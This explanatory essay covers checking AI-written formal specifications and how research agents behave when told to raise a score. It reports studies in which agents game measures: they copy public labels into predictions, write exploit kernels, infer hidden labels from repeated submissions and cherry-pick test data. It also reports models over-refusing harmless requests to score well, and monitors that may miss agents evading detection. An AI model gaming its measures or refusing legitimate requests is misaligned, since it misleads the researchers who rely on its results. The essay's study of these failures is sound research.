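*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification written by GPT-4 that expert reviewers had labelled strong but this method showed to be weak. The function had to find the elements that two arrays share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list again satisfied it. The method depends on someone choosing wrong outputs that resemble real mistakes.

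Another way to find a weak specification is to try to exploit it. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification. Specifications can also demand too much, so Vero accepts a formal proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that several specifications conflict even though a program could satisfy each one alone. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

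Running the verifier on existing code is a poor test of a specification if the code may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) explains that a faithful specification should make verification fail when the code is wrong. If verification passes, the model may have copied the code's mistake into the specification, much as the agents in Zhong and colleagues' SpecGuardBench copied details of a reference program into their checks.

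People can also check a specification by reading it. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of specifications that models had satisfied and found that about 9% were too weak and another 15% were badly translated from their source. Reading them takes time and some knowledge of the specification language, so Amster and colleagues tried to automate the check. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the first model described the specification as returning "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

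They tested the two-step version on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. The two-step version scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts at once. With the same hints as the two-step version, the single model scored 83% to 89%. When a stronger model was the judge, the two-step version had almost no advantage over a single call with those hints. All 182 unfaithful Dafny examples had passed the verifier.

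A reader who doesn't know Dafny can still judge concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs that give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For example, "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Given programs A and C for the median, such a system could ask whether the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5 or 3, which would bring up the even-length rule that the requester forgot to state.

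### A theorem and a password reset

Mathematics is the most favourable case for proof checking. Bursuc and colleagues mention Fermat's Last Theorem as a simple problem with a lengthy solution. It states that

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof runs to more than 100 pages, but people who want to rely on a machine-checked proof only have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match this sentence. Mathematicians already agree on what it means, and it won't change next month. Nor does it matter how elegant the proof is, or how long the checker takes. The statement could still contain a slip like those in CLEVER, but many people can check the same line.

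Some software comes close to this. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which has turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications and generated verified parsers from them. As with the C compiler and the HTML parsers, other people had already settled what the software should do.

Proofs can also be much harder to write than the programs they concern. One CLEVER task involves finding prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, which takes a few lines of code. Proving that the search always finishes requires showing that the sequence contains infinitely many primes, which was an open problem when Sosso and colleagues did their audit.

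For business software, writing the specification is usually the harder part. A proof could show that a password-reset link never works after 30 minutes, whereas Kiro's property-based test would try only a sample of delays, but the proof couldn't show that 30 minutes is the right limit. Lahiri also lists side effects, changing data and simultaneous operations as open problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events. Most programming changes existing software, so a team that changes a requirement may have to revise the formulas and proofs as well as the code.

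Sometimes the specification is no simpler than the program. Thakur and colleagues left the MD5 checksum out of CLEVER partly because its specification would have to describe the exact computation. Payroll and tax rules probably have the same problem, since the specification would repeat each rate and exception, and a reader could miss a wrong rate there as easily as in the code.

Proofs are more useful for the few rules in a business system that are short and widely agreed on. One example in Vero is that a new account has a balance of zero. A bank could also prove that a transfer never changes the total amount of money, and then no sequence of transfers could create or destroy any. Someone at the bank would still have to decide whether customers may overdraw their accounts.

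## What changes when the objective is a research score?

A proof can establish that a sort is correct, but showing that it is fast takes measurement. Much of machine-learning research has goals of this kind, such as higher accuracy or lower loss (a number for how wrong a model's predictions are). Suppose a requester asks an agent to speed up the median function, and times each version on a fixed set of lists. The agent cuts the time from 80 microseconds to 60, then to 55, then to 54.6. With a test suite, the agent could stop once every test passed, but a running time has no such end point. The last step may not even be an improvement, because two timings of the same program can easily differ by 0.4 microseconds.

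### Gains that come from the measurement

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, describes an agent that was choosing training data to make a model better at following instructions. Before training, the model scored 47.3% on the full test of 541 prompts. A trained version then scored 52% on a quick test of 50 prompts. The quick test had a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the apparent gain of about 5 points was weak evidence of improvement. When the agent switched to the full test, which had a standard error of 2.1 points, it found that its training had made the model worse.

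Repeated attempts add to the problem, because an agent usually keeps the version with the best score. If it measures 20 equally good versions, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. On the 50-prompt test, that is a gain of 13 points from luck alone. With 100 versions, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high.

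In MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions, agents choose their final entry by its score on validation data, which they also use to guide their search. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which choosing entries by their true test scores instead raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents can't see the test scores in practice, but the gap shows how often they chose the wrong entry by relying on validation scores. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to repeated use of the same data and to agents gaming scores that they report themselves, and says bugs can also inflate scores.

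### Faster kernels without faster training

In an appendix to the SpecBench paper, Zhao and colleagues describe a study of agents that optimise a score, which they did before their main experiments. In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran by itself, but not the real measure, which was how fast whole models trained with the new kernel. In another ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, the agent had to find better algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw its score on a few problem instances, and the real score came from a larger hidden set.

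Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on every task for 100 steps. Overall, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations improved the visible score without improving the real one.

Some of the kernels were exploits. An agent could, for example, switch off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, or write code that worked only for a few input sizes. Zhao and colleagues again count any gap as reward hacking, so other kernels may have been real improvements that had little effect on total training time. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and ordinary timing variation could hide that.

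Longer searches widened the gap on the kernel tasks. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the genuine improvements early and then increasingly find ways to exploit the measure. Part of the growth may simply come from the larger number of attempts, which gives each task more chances to show a visible gain, however small.

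### Asking the agent to review itself

Zhao and colleagues also tried prompting the model to review its code changes and scores for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. If the response flagged exploitation, later prompts included the warning. The review took place either with a fixed probability after each step or whenever the visible score reached a new best.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels: visible gain only | Algorithms: visible gain only |
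|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score helped most on the kernels and did the most damage on the algorithms, though the algorithm figures come from only ten tasks. It is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help with kernels when 10% and 20% didn't, so that result needs repeating. Reviewing may have been so unreliable because the search still favoured programs with high visible scores, whatever the review found.

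### A user who keeps asking for more

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a user, rather than a program as in the kernel study, asks for the next improvement. The study adapted 34 machine-learning competitions in which an agent trains a model for a task such as identifying dog breeds. The agent's folder contained training data and a public evaluation set with the correct answers, or labels. A hidden private set measured real performance. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

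Thirteen models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. A GPT-5.4 judge flagged 403 of them (30%) for exploiting the public labels, including at least one on every task. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but the rates for the model families match 403.

| Models | Runs with an exploit | Most common method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (4 models) | 61.0% | Copying the public labels into the predictions |
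| Claude (5 models) | 27.3% | Training on the public labels |
| Llama and DeepSeek (4 models) | About 4% | – |

In a comparison with human reviewers, the judge missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported two, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Models that did better on the private data tended to exploit more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. The Llama and DeepSeek models were weaker and rarely exploited anything, so differences between developers may explain some of the correlation.

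A smaller experiment used three of the tasks and four of the models, with 12 runs per setting. With a friendly user, who sent messages such as "Nice improvement", agents had exploited the labels by the fifth round in 3 of the 12 runs. With a demanding user, who used a lot of exclamation marks, they had done so in 9. With an abusive user, they had done so in 5, but performance on the private data was no better than with the demanding user.

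The wording of the task had a larger effect:

| Instruction about the public labels | Runs with an exploit, of 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Treat them as a held-out test set, not as data for training or tuning | 9 |
| Do not use them for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got around the milder instruction in a task that involved locating characters in old Japanese texts. It decided that it shouldn't train on the labels, but it copied them into its predictions. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one.

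The default prompt instructed agents to improve the score and mentioned that the labels were present, but didn't forbid using them. An experienced researcher would know not to copy them. Still, the drop from 12 runs to 1 suggests that the agents mostly followed an explicit rule. A team could avoid relying on the rule by keeping the labels out of the agent's folder and returning only a score.

### Extracting answers from a score

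In work at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that hiding the labels isn't a complete solution (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the lost performance that a method recovered. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

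The agents never saw the test labels, but could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some used the scores to work out the labels of the five examples they were least sure about, one at a time. If an agent changes a single prediction from "yes" to "no" and the score rises, the right answer is "no". Others trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

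Some of the progress was real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another successful method worked on the mathematics data but not the coding data. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain at least partly to how they adapted the method.

### A score that did serve research

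Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took more precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each idea, they wrote a training program that could use one GPU for about half an hour.

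Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. For a benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by specialising in the easiest benchmark.

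The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples. They submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it. Before training, another model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before it knew the result. Each problem also had another benchmark, kept in an account the agents had no permission to read.

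The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour in another. The methods they selected reduced misbehaviour in almost every audit and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, each human submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of many attempts.

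Several benchmarks were essential. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same problem. An experiment with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, gave a similar result. Some agents also found that a model could score well by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

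A check for this kind of side effect mattered even more in a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, where agents worked on ten safety problems together. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0, but it was rejected under the researchers' rules because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable model scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. Without the rule on refusals, the run's best score would have been more than twice as high, but the resulting model would have been less helpful.

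The main experiment's checks on general ability were weaker. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the tests were too small to reject a method unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

A monitor also checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating by agents that were.

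### What to settle before the agent starts

These studies suggest four decisions that a researcher should make before giving an agent a score to improve. For the GPU kernel, they might be:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| The real measure | Training speed on the models the team uses, with no loss of accuracy |
| A cheaper stand-in | The kernel's own speed, on the input sizes those models need |
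| A reserved check | Training speed on a model the agent has never timed |
| A stopping rule | 100 attempts, or fewer if training speed stops improving |

A person has to define the real measure, because an agent may never question the one it gets. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports this problem in a 12-week project. Reporting several measures and having people review the work between runs helped, but didn't solve it. Existing research code often lacks a clearly defined measure too. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents received the code and data from published studies and tried to improve the results. On 5 of the 12 tasks they seriously distorted the evaluation, for instance by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test data.

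The stand-in should be quick enough to run after every attempt, and the agent shouldn't control it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes 1,197 trials with measurements outside the agents' control. The agents improved three model-training recipes by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. A researcher can test the stand-in before the run by trying a few existing kernels to see whether the faster ones speed up training. If they don't, an agent will probably waste its effort.

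A held-out test loses its value if people use it to make choices. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so their final test was Petri, which they had not used in that choice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes another kind of check. Its agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on held-out data. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each result from a short description, without the validation data. The false gains disappeared, presumably because a short description has no room for hundreds of details that fit one dataset.

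The stopping rule should account for noise. A researcher can measure the unchanged program several times to see how much its score varies, and ignore gains that the best of 100 attempts could produce by luck. A perfect score is a poor stopping point if honest work is unlikely to reach it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, the simulated user stopped asking once the public score was perfect, and 93% of the GPT runs with an exploit ended at a perfect score.

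Stopping early may sacrifice little of the benefit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four methods for deception, from the bottom to the top of the leaderboard. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Eight audited methods are too few to show where improvement generally ends, but in both cases moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought little or no measurable benefit.

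Some research goals have no real measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can measure deception in a small model because they have already built several tests for it. For a danger nobody has seen yet, they would have to invent a test and would have no known cases to check it against.
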